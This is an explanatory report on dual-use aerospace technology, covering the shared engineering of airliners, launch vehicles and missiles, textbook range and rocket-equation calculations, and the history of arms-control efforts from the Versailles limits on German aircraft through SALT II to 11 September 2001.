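# Dual-use technology in aerospace: why airliners, launch vehicles and cruise missiles share engineering but are governed differently

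## What do airliners, launch vehicles and cruise missiles share, and where do their designs part?

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications, and it is common in aerospace. Some missiles use smaller jet engines similar to those that power airliners. A rocket that can put a weather satellite into orbit has most of what it needs to carry a warhead to another continent. But governments treat these machines very differently. Regulators approve an airliner's design for carrying passengers and license a satellite launcher launch by launch, while armed forces keep cruise missiles as weapons. Whether the shared engineering makes the civilian machines dangerous depends largely on what they have in common with the weapons.

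An airliner flies on its wings, burns its fuel with oxygen from the air around it, and lands so that it can fly again a few hours later. A launch vehicle is a rocket that puts a payload into orbit. It climbs on thrust instead of wings, and it carries its own oxidiser because it has to keep burning where there is no air. A cruise missile is an uncrewed, winged weapon that flies under power to its target. It flies by the same physics as a small aeroplane but is not designed to land.

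The launch vehicle has a military relative of its own, the ballistic missile: a rocket weapon that burns its engines only at the start of its flight and then coasts to its target. The two are very close. The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary arrangement of 1987 in which 35 states coordinate export controls on missiles, rockets and drones, and the US government writes a handbook to its control list. In that handbook, MTCR (2017), the critical differences between a launcher and a ballistic missile are the payload and the intended use. Many launchers grew out of ballistic missiles and still share parts with them. (A warhead also has to survive its fall back through the atmosphere, which a satellite on its way up does not.)

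So the resemblances run in two pairs, airliner with cruise missile and launcher with ballistic missile, and the second pair is much the closer.

### Knowledge, parts and whole machines

Two machines can share the knowledge behind them, the components and tools used to make them, or the complete design. People can easily switch between these levels partway through an argument about dual use, and the conclusion depends on the level.

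Knowledge is the widest level and the hardest to control. The MTCR list defines "technology" as the specific information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. This includes documents, such as blueprints and manuals, and help from people, such as training, consulting and working skill. The regime makes a large exception for basic scientific research and anything in the public domain. Standard programs that simulate a rocket's motion, for example, work for a missile or a launcher of any size, and a number of them are public. Boeing's *787 Airplane Characteristics for Airport Planning* (2025), a manual on the company's long-haul airliner, carries a notice on its opening page that neither of the two main sets of US export rules applies to it. But no one learns from a manual alone to make the steel bearings that a missile-guidance gyroscope may need, which are an eighth of an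 inch across with tolerances in the ten-millionths of an inch.

Some missile and rocket components and production tools have other uses, while others are specialized. According to the MTCR handbook, the turbofan engines in cruise missiles are "similar in design and operation" to those of civilian aircraft, but smaller and less powerful, and they can be used directly in crewed aircraft and helicopters. Carbon material suitable for a warhead's heat shield is also used in disc brakes. Computer-controlled lathes cut rocket nozzles as well as many civilian parts, and the software that schedules work in a missile plant could, with modifications, do the same in a car plant. The large assembly jigs that hold the sections of a rocket in line while workers join them are less adaptable. Each usually fits one type of rocket, and modifying it for anything else is rarely practical.

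In *Dual Use Deception*, a study of how technology affects arms control, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) rate technologies on distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. They rate internal combustion engines, satellite navigation and industrial manufacturing low on distinguishability and high on integration, so an inspector who finds such an item in a factory learns very little about whether its use is military. They rate another enabling technology, stealth (hiding from radar), as easy to distinguish.

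As complete vehicles, launchers and ballistic missiles are nearly the same. According to the MTCR handbook, a launcher can serve as a ballistic missile if it is given a weapons payload and different guidance algorithms. Airliners and cruise missiles have no such overlap. The closest complete vehicle to a cruise missile is a larger drone, and the critical difference, according to the handbook, is that drones are designed to be reused, so they have landing gear and bigger wings, much like crewed aircraft.

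### Subsystem by subsystem

The table compares the three machines part by part. "Adapted" means that two machines use the same kind of device, but an engineer could not move it from one to the other without modifying it.

| Subsystem | Airliner | Launch vehicle | Cruise missile | Shared, adapted or unique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propulsion | Large turbofans | Rocket engines or motors with their own oxidiser | Small turbofan or turbojet, with a rocket booster for launch from land or sea | Jet engine adapted between airliner and missile; main rocket engine unique to the launcher |
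| Guidance | Inertial sensors, satellite navigation, a crew | Inertial sensors and a computer with a set trajectory | Inertial sensors with corrections from satellites or terrain maps, then a sensor that finds the target | Inertial sensing shared; target sensor unique to the missile |
| Structure | Pressurised cabin, long wings | Thin-walled tanks that double as the body | Slim body, short wings that often fold | Materials largely shared; layout unique to each |
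| Flight control | Moving surfaces on wings and tail | Swivelling engines or nozzles | Moving fins at the tail | Actuators adapted across all three; steering by the main engine unique to the launcher |
| Payload | Passengers, baggage, freight | Satellites and their adapters | Warhead, with the mechanism that arms and fires it | Unique to each |

If a ballistic missile replaced the launch vehicle in the table, most of the column would stay the same, though the guidance program and the payload would change. The airliner and the cruise missile have something in common in every row but the last, but they have almost no interchangeable parts.

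Airliners and cruise missiles both use inertial guidance, but they correct its errors with different equipment. An inertial system measures its own accelerations and rotations and calculates its position from them. Small errors accumulate, so the vehicle slowly drifts off course. An airliner's crew can correct the drift with satellite or radio signals. The Tomahawk, a long-range cruise missile of the US Navy, has no crew, and its nuclear version could not rely on satellites that might not survive a war. Its designers gave it a system that compares the ground below with stored maps. Lewis and Postol (1992), in *Long-range Nuclear Cruise Missiles and Stability*, put the resulting accuracy at 60 to 80 metres or better, almost regardless of range. The system was inflexible, however, because planners had to survey every low-level path in advance.

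### How far an aircraft can fly

Engineers calculate the range of airliners and cruise missiles in the same way. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Breguet Range Equation*, lecture notes for engineering students, derives the formula from very few assumptions.

In level flight, lift equals weight and thrust equals drag. Engineers write the ratio of lift to drag as L/D, so the thrust an aircraft needs is its weight divided by L/D. Fuel pays for that thrust. Each kilogram releases an amount of energy h, and the engine turns a fraction of it, η, into useful push. It follows that the fuel an aircraft burns over the next kilometre is proportional to what the aircraft weighs right now. Add up all the kilometres, with the aircraft getting lighter as it goes, and the range R comes out as

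R = η × (h / g) × (L/D) × ln(W₁ / W₂)

where g is the acceleration of gravity, W₁ the weight at the start of cruise, W₂ the weight at the end, and ln the natural logarithm. The engine makers control η, the aerodynamicists L/D, and the structural engineers much of the weight ratio. The logarithm is what hurts. Extra fuel has to carry itself, so each additional tonne buys less distance than the one before. (Nobody seems to know why Louis Breguet's name stuck to the formula. The earliest known derivation is in an American report of 1919 by J. G. Coffin that does not mention Breguet.)

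A Boeing 787-10 has an empty weight of 135,500 kg and a maximum take-off weight of 254,011 kg, according to *weight and performance calculations for the Boeing 787-10*, a hobbyist's page on aircraftinvestigation.info. If it carries 336 passengers at 100 kg each with their bags, and fuel makes up the rest of the allowance, it weighs 254 tonnes at the start and 169 once the fuel is burnt, a ratio of 1.50. Poll and Schumann (2020) use 43 megajoules per kilogram for kerosene in *An Estimation Method for the Fuel Burn*. MIT's typical values for modern aircraft are 0.2 to 0.4 for η and 15 to 20 for L/D. With 0.35 and 18, the equation gives a range of about 11,200 km, and Boeing's *787 Dreamliner family* page lists 11,730 km for the same number of passengers. The equation gives roughly the right range, but the match is this close partly by luck, because the calculation ignores the climb, the descent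 and the fuel that an airliner must keep in reserve, and these omissions happen to offset cautious guesses about the engine and wing.

Lewis and Postol wanted to know how far the Tomahawk could really fly, since the official figure of 2,500 km allowed for detours and low flying. They had no access to its test data, so they took its weights and dimensions from published papers and company material, estimated its drag with methods from aircraft design textbooks, and put the results through the Breguet equation. The nuclear version weighs 1,184 kg, of which they estimate 513 kg is usable fuel, giving a weight ratio of 1.76. That is better than the airliner's, but the missile's L/D and η are worse. At sea level and 0.55 times the speed of sound, their drag formula gives an L/D that falls from 9.6 to 7.0 as the missile gets lighter, with an average of 8.4. They judge that the engine burns 0.9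 to 1.0 pounds of fuel an hour for each pound of thrust, and the middle of that range corresponds to an η of only 0.16.

| | 787-10 | Tomahawk, nuclear | Tomahawk, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | 33,600 kg of passengers and bags | 123 kg warhead | 450 kg warhead |
| Weight at start | 254,011 kg | 1,184 kg | 1,293 kg |
| Fuel burned | 84,900 kg | 513 kg | 272 kg |
| L/D | 18 | 8.4 | 9.5 |
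| η | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Range from the equation | 11,200 km | 3,400 km | 1,600 km |

The stepwise calculation by Lewis and Postol gives 3,330 km for the nuclear missile at this speed and height, so the shortcut introduces little error. For the same ratio of starting to final weight, the airliner would go more than four times as far as the missile. Some of this gap in efficiency comes from the missile's tiny engine and stubby wings, and some from flying through thick air close to the ground. Two academics could get this far with textbooks because the knowledge needed to analyse a cruise missile is the same as for any other aircraft.

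The last two columns show how range trades against payload. The conventional Tomahawk carries a warhead 327 kg heavier than the nuclear one and somewhat heavier guidance. These take up room and weight that the nuclear version uses for fuel, so the conventional version has less than half the range. Airlines make the same trade every day, but lose a smaller share of range. The equation gives the 787-10 a range of 7,600 km with its structural limit of 57 tonnes of payload, and 13,700 km with full tanks, which leave only 19 tonnes for payload. When US regulators cleared higher take-off weights for the two larger 787 models, Boeing advertised the gain as "more payload or more range". Boeing's newer range figure for the 787-10 is up to 13,890 km.

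Trading fuel for payload complicates arms control because it means that no missile has a single range. A conventional Tomahawk that only had to travel 300 km would need roughly 55 kg of its 272 kg of fuel, which would free more than 200 kg for a bigger warhead if the airframe had room for one. This is why, under the MTCR rules, governments are supposed to judge a rocket or drone by what it could carry after such a swap, regardless of its advertised performance.

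### How a launcher reaches orbit

A rocket's designers count speed where an aircraft's designers count distance. NASA's *Ideal Rocket Equation* starts from momentum. At each instant the engine throws a little mass backwards and the rest of the rocket gains a little speed forwards. As the rocket gets lighter, every kilogram of exhaust adds more speed than the last. Over the whole burn the gain in speed, Δv, is

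Δv = vₑ × ln(m₁ / m₂)

with vₑ for the effective speed of the exhaust, m₁ for the mass with full tanks and m₂ for the mass with empty ones. The logarithm is the one in the range equation, and for the same reason: both machines burn away their own weight.

But a launch vehicle needs a much higher mass ratio than an airliner. NASA calculates that a rocket with a good hydrogen-burning engine needs a ratio of about 10 to reach an orbit 200 miles up, which requires a speed of about 7.6 km/s. At that ratio, nine tenths of the rocket's mass on the pad is propellant. The structure and engines make up most of the rest, leaving around 1% for the payload. The airliner in the table above had a ratio of 1.5, and passengers and bags made up 13% of its take-off weight.

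A rocket needs enough propellant for more than its orbital speed, because gravity and air resistance slow it on the way up. Homo Deus Lab's *Rocket Staging* puts the total for a low orbit at about 9.4 km/s, including about 1.5 km/s for these losses. A textbook problem in Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University's *Worked Examples* uses an exhaust speed of 3,187 m/s and a structure that makes up 6% of a stage's own mass. With those values, a single-stage rocket could not reach low orbit even without a payload. Its launch mass would have to be 19 times its final mass, so no more than 5.2% of the launch mass could remain at the end, but the empty structure alone makes up 6%.

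Two stages solve the problem, because the rocket drops the empty lower tanks and engines halfway and no longer has to accelerate them. If each stage supplies 4,700 m/s, each needs a mass ratio of 4.37. To put a 10-tonne satellite into orbit, the upper stage needs 42.9 tonnes of propellant and 2.7 tonnes of structure, which makes 55.7 tonnes with the satellite. To carry all of that, the lower stage needs 239 tonnes of propellant and 15.3 tonnes of structure. The whole vehicle weighs 310 tonnes, and the satellite makes up 3.2% of that. This launcher is hypothetical, and a real one would differ in its details (designers rarely split the work evenly between stages, for example), but the proportions are about right.

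If the same imaginary rocket carries 20 tonnes instead of 10, the total speed it can gain falls to about 7.8 km/s, and the payload comes down thousands of kilometres away instead of reaching orbit. A launcher can therefore carry a heavier payload between two places on Earth than it can put into orbit. The MTCR handbook notes that a small rocket rated by its maker for satellites of less than 500 kg might well carry more than 500 kg farther than 300 km.

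A tonne of extra metal in a rocket's upper stage reduces the satellite mass it can carry by a full tonne. In the lower stage, which the rocket drops early, the same tonne reduces it by only about 150 kg. Rockets therefore have thin tank walls and very little margin anywhere.

### What each machine is for

An airliner must carry people safely for tens of thousands of flight hours, so its designers plan for failure. A twin-engined airliner must be able to keep flying on one engine, and it carries spare hydraulic, electrical and computing systems so that no single fault brings it down. All this adds weight, and the empty aircraft makes up more than half of the 787-10's maximum take-off weight. Regulators certify the design only after its makers have shown that it is safe, and airlines then inspect and repair each aircraft for decades.

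The Tomahawk flies only once, so it has no landing gear, and its engine will never have to run in use for much more than the five hours it takes to cover 3,400 km at the speed in the table. Lewis and Postol give the weight of a near-identical engine, from the air-launched missile of the same generation, as 145 pounds (66 kg) and its thrust as 635 pounds. Cruise missile engines often start with a small explosive cartridge, which is sensible if nobody will need to restart them. Such an engine would be unsuitable for an airliner, whose own engines are far too large for a missile half a metre across. Many cruise missiles also have folding wings so that they fit in a sealed metal canister, which can serve as both shipping crate and launch tube.

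Much of the remaining effort goes into making the missile hard to detect. Lewis and Postol cite a radar cross-section, the apparent size of an object on radar, of about 0.1 square metres for the Tomahawk from the front, and 10 or 20 times that for a small jet. Flying low also hides the missile behind hills and below the horizon, but it burns more fuel. They estimate that the nuclear Tomahawk, at its best speeds, could fly 4,600 km at an altitude of 6.1 km but only 3,400 km at sea level. Losing a quarter of its range would put an airline out of business, but a navy will accept that loss if it helps the missile reach its target.

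Launch customers want to send up payload at an affordable price, and they can usually wait. Large launchers typically use liquid propellants, which suit these customers because they deliver more push for a given mass than solid propellants do. But many liquid propellants are toxic, corrosive or extremely cold, and crews generally cannot load them long in advance. Workers bring the stages to the launch site in pieces, join and test them, stand the rocket up and fill it, which may take days. A commander who expects an attack can't wait that long. Solid propellant can be stored in the motor for years, so a missile that burns it can wait on a truck or in a submarine and launch at short notice.

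Launchers tend to use liquid propellants, while ballistic missiles tend to use solid ones. But some launchers use solid motors for extra thrust early in the flight, and some intercontinental missiles burn liquids. An observer who saw only a liquid-fuelled stage could not be sure whether it was meant for a launcher or a missile.

### Two forms of the association claim

Someone who sees this much common engineering may make what this report calls the association claim, that a civilian technology is unsafe because it shares a technical base with a weapon. The strong version is that any civil use of a technology that can arm a state is itself a danger. The weak version is that a shared base makes arming easier, by an amount that varies from case to case.

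Governments can change their intentions in a week, while factories and skilled workforces take years to build. A state that already has them for civilian reasons therefore keeps the option of using them to make weapons, whatever it promises its neighbours. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of Germany after the First World War, when the Treaty of Versailles limited its arms production and Allied inspectors had some 7,000 factories to watch. The inspectors had orders to separate general-purpose machinery from machinery meant for war material, but they often couldn't because many machines served both purposes. The firm Rhein-Metall managed to produce artillery under a civilian guise.

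That episode also shows what is wrong with the strong form. Germany argued that it needed the same factories to pay its reparations. Anyone who holds that the civil use is itself the danger must be willing to give up that use, and has no basis for deciding where to stop, because even the Breguet equation or a lathe can help to arm a state. A rule that puts lecture notes, a lathe and a finished rocket stage in one class does not help an inspector decide what to inspect first.

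The weak form is much easier to believe, and the subsystems show that it is clearly true in at least some cases. But it is not very informative without an estimate of how much the civilian technology helps. That depends on how much work remains after the civilian technology has contributed, and whether the state could have got the same help elsewhere. The answers differ widely among the machines compared here. An airline's fleet gives a country mechanics, navigation equipment and experience with jet engines, but no engine that fits a missile 52 centimetres wide and no way to steer one at low level without a pilot. A satellite launcher gives it working rocket stages that can carry a heavy load between continents.

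## Can an airliner be turned into a bomber?

An airliner is much closer to a bomber than to a cruise missile. Airliners and bombers are both crewed, reusable and built to carry heavy loads a long way. Just after the First World War, they were often the same aircraft. In March 1920, a British air minister told Parliament that most of the country's civil aircraft were adapted war types (Hansard, 1920). *Zulassung und Kennzeichnung der deutschen Zivilflugzeuge 1914-1934* (Vocke, 1981), a history of German aircraft registration, lists 135 civil aircraft that Allied inspectors had approved by March 1921, of which 122 had started out as military aircraft.

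Converting an airliner into a bomber could be a small job. A Bavarian company fitted a twin-engined Friedrichshafen, a wartime bomber, with a passenger cabin that had a large door, windows and wicker chairs for eight. Allied inspectors saw the test flight and destroyed the aircraft. They feared that Germany could use a large stock of such aircraft to build up a secret air force, and the chairs were easy to remove.

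### Limits on German civil aircraft

The Treaty of Versailles, in force from January 1920, barred Germany from having a military or naval air force. Germany could not make or import any aircraft for six months, and it had to hand over its military aircraft, engines and parts. But the treaty left Germany free to run civil air services, so inspectors needed a way to tell a civil aircraft from a military one.

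The inspectors first checked whether an aircraft had been built to a military order. If it had, they treated it as military, even if an airline had since bought it. After long negotiations they let Germany keep 145 former warplanes, but the owners had to pay for them again and paint a star on the side. The inspectors had some reason to be suspicious. In the autumn of 1919 the airline Deutsche Luft-Reederei had 62 aircraft, far more than its few routes seemed to need. Vocke explains that old aircraft and engines kept breaking down, but also that the German army, which had no aircraft left, borrowed the airlines' planes for courier and observation flights and received regular lists of where they were.

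The six-month ban on manufacture lasted more than two years, because the Allies refused to lift it until Germany had surrendered everything. In June 1920 they put the shortfall at 1,400 aircraft and 5,000 engines. Inspectors caught firms hiding spare engines behind false walls and stamping forged numbers on others. Junkers kept building its F 13 airliner, and the inspectors estimated in February 1922 that it had made about 100 during the ban. The two sides eventually agreed that the Allies would take a quarter of all the aircraft built in that period, but by then many of the F 13s were abroad.

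When the ban ended on 5 May 1922, the Allies switched to a definition based mainly on performance. *German Air Traffic*, a report in New Zealand's Evening Post that July, gives the limits as Laurent Eynac, the French under-secretary for air, described them. An aircraft that exceeded any limit counted as military, and Germany could not build it.

| Feature | Limit for a German civil aircraft |
|---|---|
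| Ceiling | 4,000 m |
| Speed | 170 km/h at 2,000 m |
| Load | 600 kg |
| Fuel | A set maximum |
| Control | No ability to fly without a pilot |
| Fittings | None suited to military equipment |
| Airship volume | 30,000 m³ if rigid, 25,000 m³ if semi-rigid, 20,000 m³ if non-rigid |

Germany also had to declare its aircraft factories, register every aircraft, pilot and trainee, and keep no more spare engines than civil flying needed. A small Allied committee checked each new design before the manufacturer could start work. The ban on pilotless aircraft came decades before the cruise missile became a common weapon.

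A load of 600 kg is about six people with their bags, and the limit on fuel kept designers from trading payload for extra range. These restrictions harmed civil aviation. The makers of the Staaken E.4/20, an all-metal airliner with four engines and room for 12 to 18 passengers, finished it in September 1920 but had to scrap it in November 1922. It could fly at more than 200 km/h at a time when the best fighters were hardly faster.

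German manufacturers objected that the limits made flying more dangerous. In *German Aircraft*, another Evening Post report from July 1922, the director of their association, Felix Kasinger, argued that there was not yet a clear distinction between civil and military aircraft, and that an aeroplane needs a reserve of power for bad weather. The International Air Traffic Association held that two thirds of full power should be enough for normal cruising. Near top speed, the power an aircraft needs rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so an airliner limited to 170 km/h would have to cruise at about 150 km/h to keep a third of its power in reserve. Kasinger thought the real aim of the limits was to cripple German industry. The chancellor, Hans Luther, took the same view three years later, according to the Northern Advocate's *German Aeronautics* (1925).

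Both sides had reasonable arguments. In May 1922, the secretary of state for air told Parliament that Germany had 225 aircraft available for civil transport, including 100 old military ones, reportedly in bad condition (Hansard, 1922). These did not amount to a bomber fleet, but Eynac was concerned about Germany's factories, which he believed could soon build between 5,000 and 20,000 commercial aircraft.

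The Allies did not apply the same test to themselves. The secretary of state explained in Hansard (1923) that, for a British aircraft flying into Germany, it was enough that its makers had designed it "for commercial use only" and that it was not of a military type. But some British airliners counted as military under the Allies' own limits, which Hansard (1924) calls the "Nine Rules". In 1924 the German government warned that it would stop letting Imperial Airways, the British airline, fly such aircraft over Germany.

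German firms also found ways round the limits. With government encouragement, Junkers moved production to Russia and Sweden, Dornier to Switzerland and Italy, and Heinkel to Sweden. Junkers' three-engined airliner, the G 24, was too powerful for the rules, so the company applied for approval under the name "G 23" with weaker engines. The full-powered aircraft then flew German routes under Swedish and Swiss registrations. Vocke reproduces a letter of September 1925 in which the transport ministry sharply reprimanded the Junkers airline for holding public ceremonies to name "Swedish" aircraft after German places.

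The Allies were supposed to update the limits every two years, but they missed the 1924 review and changed little in 1925. The next year they dropped the limits. UK Parliament's *Protocol constituting an Agreement for the application of Article 198* (1926) lists Germany and five Allied states as signatories on 7 May. Germany still could not have military aircraft, but its airliners could now be as large and fast as anyone's. The German regulations that followed dealt with specifically military features. According to *German Holds Control of Air In Berlin*, an American newspaper report, aircraft could have no armour or weapon mountings, and nobody could build one that an operator could steer from a central point.

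The performance limits seem to have caused no more than a delay. German authorities registered only about 50 new aircraft a year in 1921 and 1922, compared with 310 in 1925, but the design teams survived. *Tail-less 'Plane Tried*, a 1929 newspaper report, describes German designers working to improve aerodynamics and reduce engine power while their foreign rivals relied on bigger engines. Better aerodynamics means a higher lift-to-drag ratio (L/D) in the range equation, which none of the reported rules limited and which helps a bomber as much as an airliner. The civil register grew by about 510 aircraft in 1933 and by another 583 in the first three months of 1934, as a new government trained pilots and built up a disguised air force.

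### Plans to give large aircraft to the League of Nations

By the early 1930s people worried that any country's airliners could be turned into bombers. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2010) traces the British debate to the "knock-out blow" theory that bombers would attack cities at the start of a war and break civilian morale within days or weeks. Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told Parliament in November 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". In the same speech he spoke favourably, though without much hope, of abolishing all air forces and putting civil aviation under international control.

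P. R. C. Groves, a retired brigadier-general and air-power theorist, had explained ten years earlier why Baldwin's two measures went together. If every state scrapped its bombers, the state with the most airliners would have the strongest makeshift bomber force, and Britain's airlines were small. Groves also wanted the government to subsidise those airlines so that they could form the basis of a bomber fleet in wartime.

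*Technological Internationalism* (Zaidi, 2021) describes plans connected with the Geneva disarmament conference of 1932. Under these plans, states would give their bombers and large airliners to the League of Nations, the forerunner of the United Nations, and keep only light aircraft. The League would run its own air force and airline. Several governments, including those of France and Spain, proposed creating an international air force or internationalising civil aviation.

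In 1934 the disarmament expert Philip Noel Baker published perhaps the most influential British plan for a League of Nations air force. He wanted about 1,000 aircraft for Europe, including fighters but no bombers, based in small countries that no neighbour would fear. The force would cost at most £20 million a year, a fifth of what European states were spending on their air forces. In peacetime its detachments would stand by at airfields across the continent and watch for anyone converting civil aircraft to military use.

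The choice of fighters looks strange, because Noel Baker agreed with Baldwin that air defence against bombers was nearly hopeless. His answer was that, once states had disarmed, the League's pilots would meet nothing but converted airliners, which would be much worse than purpose-built fighters. So the plan assumed that converted airliners were dangerous enough to need policing and weak enough for 1,000 fighters to deal with. Both could be true in a world without real bombers, but in any other world a converted airliner would add little to the threat. (If the fighters failed, Noel Baker expected the League to gather civil aircraft from other countries and bomb the aggressor's cities with them.)

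A committee whose secretary was the journalist Jonathan Griffin preferred to remove the temptation to turn airliners into bombers by changing who owned them. Its proposed company, World Airways, would own all civil aircraft and airfields, and no country could supply more than a tenth of its staff. Post offices would sell the shares to the public. The company would not be allowed to insure its property against war, so that small shareholders around the world would lose money if war broke out anywhere.

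Such ideas had wide support. Labour put international control of civil aviation into its 1935 manifesto, and Winston Churchill became president of the British section of the New Commonwealth, the main campaign for an international police force. But the Conservative MP Harold Balfour said that Britain could not give up the right to develop aviation for its own needs. J. M. Spaight, a lawyer at the Air Ministry, doubted that any nation would let the League decide questions of war and peace. The pacifist Helena Swanwick expected an international air force to arrive too late to do anything except devastate the aggressor's country.

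In *Conquest of Air*, a 1933 newspaper piece, the MP Noel Whiteside made much the same commercial argument as the German manufacturers had. He pointed out that aircraft makers already bought across borders, so a German Heinkel might fly with a British engine, and that customers chose the most reliable engine and the safest aircraft. International control of power or size, he wrote, would be disastrous and would make passenger transport less safe. He also thought that the League could no more control civil flying than it could control motor cars. That comparison was weaker, since airliners were few and kept to known airfields, but control did have a real drawback. Airlines buy speed, range and load, so a state that limits them to weaken a possible bomber also makes the airliner worse.

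The plans depended on the most threatening states taking part, and by 1937 it was clear that Germany and Italy would not. L. E. O. Charlton, a former air commodore and one of the keenest advocates, calculated that the force would now need some 3,000 aircraft to outnumber the largest national air force by a third. After the Munich agreement of 1938, he called for faster rearmament instead.

### German airliners at war

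Germany, meanwhile, had turned an airliner into a bomber, as the campaigners feared. The German production plan for 1934–35, reproduced in Nagamine (2016), included 450 Junkers Ju 52s as auxiliary bombers and 372 Dornier bombers. The converted Ju 52 therefore made up more than half of the conventional bombers planned for land operations, excluding dive-bombers and a mixed group of new types.

Junkers designed the Ju 52 as a transport, and its three-engined version became the standard airliner of Deutsche Luft Hansa. The bomber version had bomb racks in the fuselage and a few machine guns. It was slow and hard to defend, but Germany had few alternatives in 1934. Ju 52s were among the aircraft that bombed the Spanish town of Guernica in 1937. Once better bombers arrived, the air force used the Ju 52 mostly as a transport for troops and supplies.

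Heinkel planned the He 111 as both an airliner and a bomber, although it looked like another converted airliner. The first prototype to fly, in February 1935, was a bomber. The next year, the company publicly showed an airliner version with ten seats, four of them in a smoking compartment in the space of the bomb bay. Ten seats were too few to make money, and the airline took only a handful of the aircraft. An inspector applying the Nine Rules could have rejected the He 111 for its speed, but the same test would have rejected any good airliner of 1936. The narrow cabin and the oddly placed smoking compartment were better clues that the aircraft was also designed as a bomber.

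Focke-Wulf, by contrast, designed the four-engined Fw 200 for long passenger routes, and in August 1938 one flew nonstop from Berlin to New York. During the war the German air force needed a long-range aircraft to find and attack ships in the Atlantic and had no suitable bomber, so it armed the Fw 200. The aircraft was very effective in 1940 and 1941 against merchant ships with little defence. But Focke-Wulf had designed the structure for the lighter stresses of airline service, and with the added weight of bombs, guns and extra fuel, the fuselages of some aircraft broke on landing. When the Allies brought fighters to sea, the Fw 200 could no longer attack safely.

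These cases only partly support the fear that airliners can be turned into bombers. The Ju 52 and the Fw 200 served as stopgaps while Germany lacked a suitable bomber, and both did badly against serious opposition. The He 111, which was a bomber from the start, did far more damage. Germany could pass it off as an airliner for about a year because nobody was inspecting German factories any longer.

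### Why airlines stayed national in 1944

The idea of international control came back as the Allies approached victory. In November 1944, more than fifty states met in Chicago to settle the rules of post-war flying. Australia and New Zealand proposed that an international body should own and operate the main long-distance routes, but the conference rejected the proposal. Britain wanted an authority that would share out routes and flights, while the United States wanted airlines to compete freely.

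The commercial stakes were much higher than in 1932. American factories had built most of the Allies' transport aircraft during the war, and the United States expected to dominate long-distance flying. The American Historical Association's *How Free Are the Skyways?* (1945), a discussion pamphlet for soldiers, described the country as rich in planes and engineering skill and looked forward to an era of intercontinental flights. A government in that position had little reason to hand its airlines to an international company. Other states feared American competition, but they wanted airlines of their own, and each insisted on controlling the air above its territory. The conference confirmed that control and set up an organisation for technical standards. Governments then bargained over routes in pairs. (The convention they signed covers civil aircraft and leaves out those in military, customs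 or police service, a legal division by use.)

The security argument had also weakened. According to the pamphlet, most civil aircraft were hard to convert for combat, and the military aircraft of the war had little commercial value. It attributed the military value of airlines instead to pilots with long-distance experience, maps of foreign territory and factories able to build large aircraft. Taking airliners from their owners would have removed only part of that value. Supporters of international air power could still place their hopes in the new United Nations, whose charter calls for members to keep air force units ready for joint action. The UN never formed an air force, and Zaidi describes how the campaigners turned to atomic energy, which now frightened people more.

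### Airliners, bombers and missile carriers

After 1945 the designs of airliners and bombers diverged further, partly because of where each carries its load. Bombs must hang near the aircraft's centre of gravity, or the aircraft will pitch up or down when the crew drops them. In a typical jet airliner, the structure that joins the wings runs through the lower fuselage at that point. A bomber such as the American B-52 has its wings at the top of the fuselage, which leaves space below for a bomb bay. An airliner's fuselage is also pressurised, so every large hole cut in it requires extra reinforcement. Later bombers also had to fly low or hide from radar, abilities that airlines don't need.

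Armed forces still buy airliners in quantity, mostly for work that resembles airline flying. The US Navy uses one version of the Boeing 737, the C-40, to carry people and cargo, and Australia's air force uses another, the E-7, to carry a large radar. The version closest to a bomber is the US Navy's P-8 Poseidon, which hunts submarines and can attack ships. It carries torpedoes in a bay behind the wing and missiles under the wings. Boeing strengthens the structure and adds the bay while it builds the aircraft, because refitting a used airliner would be much harder. The P-8 does much the same job as the Fw 200 did. An airliner suits that job because the crew must stay over the sea for hours with a lot of equipment, usually far from enemy fighters.

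In the 1970s the cruise missile briefly made the airliner attractive for nuclear attack as well. Bombers had needed speed, low flight or electronic defences to reach their targets. An aircraft whose missiles could fly the last 2,000 km could stay outside the enemy's defences, so it mainly needed range and space for missiles. After President Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, Boeing studied a version of its 747 that could carry up to 72 cruise missiles, compared with 20 on a B-52. Rotating launchers would eject them one at a time through a door near the tail. Each missile weighed about 1.4 tonnes, so a full load weighed about 100 tonnes without the launchers, close to the most a 747 freighter could lift. The US Air Force put its missiles on B-52s instead, and nobody built the 747 carrier.

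The proposal still posed a problem for arms control. If 747s could carry long-range missiles, Soviet analysts could not have counted American nuclear launchers from satellite photographs, and American analysts would have had the same trouble with large Soviet transports. SALT II, the strategic arms treaty the two countries signed in 1979, addressed this problem in Article VIII, which prohibited them from converting aircraft other than bombers to carry cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 km. They could still build new aircraft as missile carriers, but these counted towards the treaty's limit on strategic weapons.

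To distinguish aircraft that looked alike but did different jobs, the SALT II negotiators used "functionally related observable differences". These were visible features that showed whether an aircraft could perform a given mission, such as that of a heavy bomber. The features had to be connected with what the aircraft could do, so a coat of paint was not enough, and the other side had to be able to check them with its own satellites and other sensors. The Soviet Union agreed to add such features to 31 tankers of the same type as one of its heavy bombers, so that the tankers would not count as bombers. The United States added curved fairings at the wing roots of the B-52s that carried cruise missiles. The US Senate never ratified the treaty, but both countries largely kept to its limits for several years.

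This was a much better tool than the Nine Rules of 1922, with which the Allies tried to make civil aircraft too weak to be bombers and held back airlines as a result. The negotiators of 1979 made an aircraft's military role visible without limiting its performance. Their method worked because a bomb bay or a missile rack is big, which is why Vaynman and Volpe rate military aircraft as easy to distinguish from civil ones. It would have worked less well for a small change inside the fuselage, and it could not reveal what a crew intended to do.

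### 11 September 2001

On 11 September 2001, nineteen members of al-Qaeda hijacked four American airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and one into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a field after passengers fought back. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people. The hijackers had knives, and some had taken flying lessons at ordinary American schools. They did not need to modify the aircraft. The two that hit the World Trade Center each carried roughly 30 tonnes of fuel, and the fires that followed the impacts brought the towers down.

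None of the earlier methods of control was designed to prevent this kind of attack. An observer could have inspected the aircraft that morning and correctly reported that they were civil. The interwar planners had expected a government to convert an airline's fleet, which takes time, workshops and many people who might reveal the plan, but the hijackers needed control of each cockpit for only about an hour or less. A limit on fuel and size would have reduced the damage, but a limit strict enough to make a significant difference would have ended long-distance air travel.

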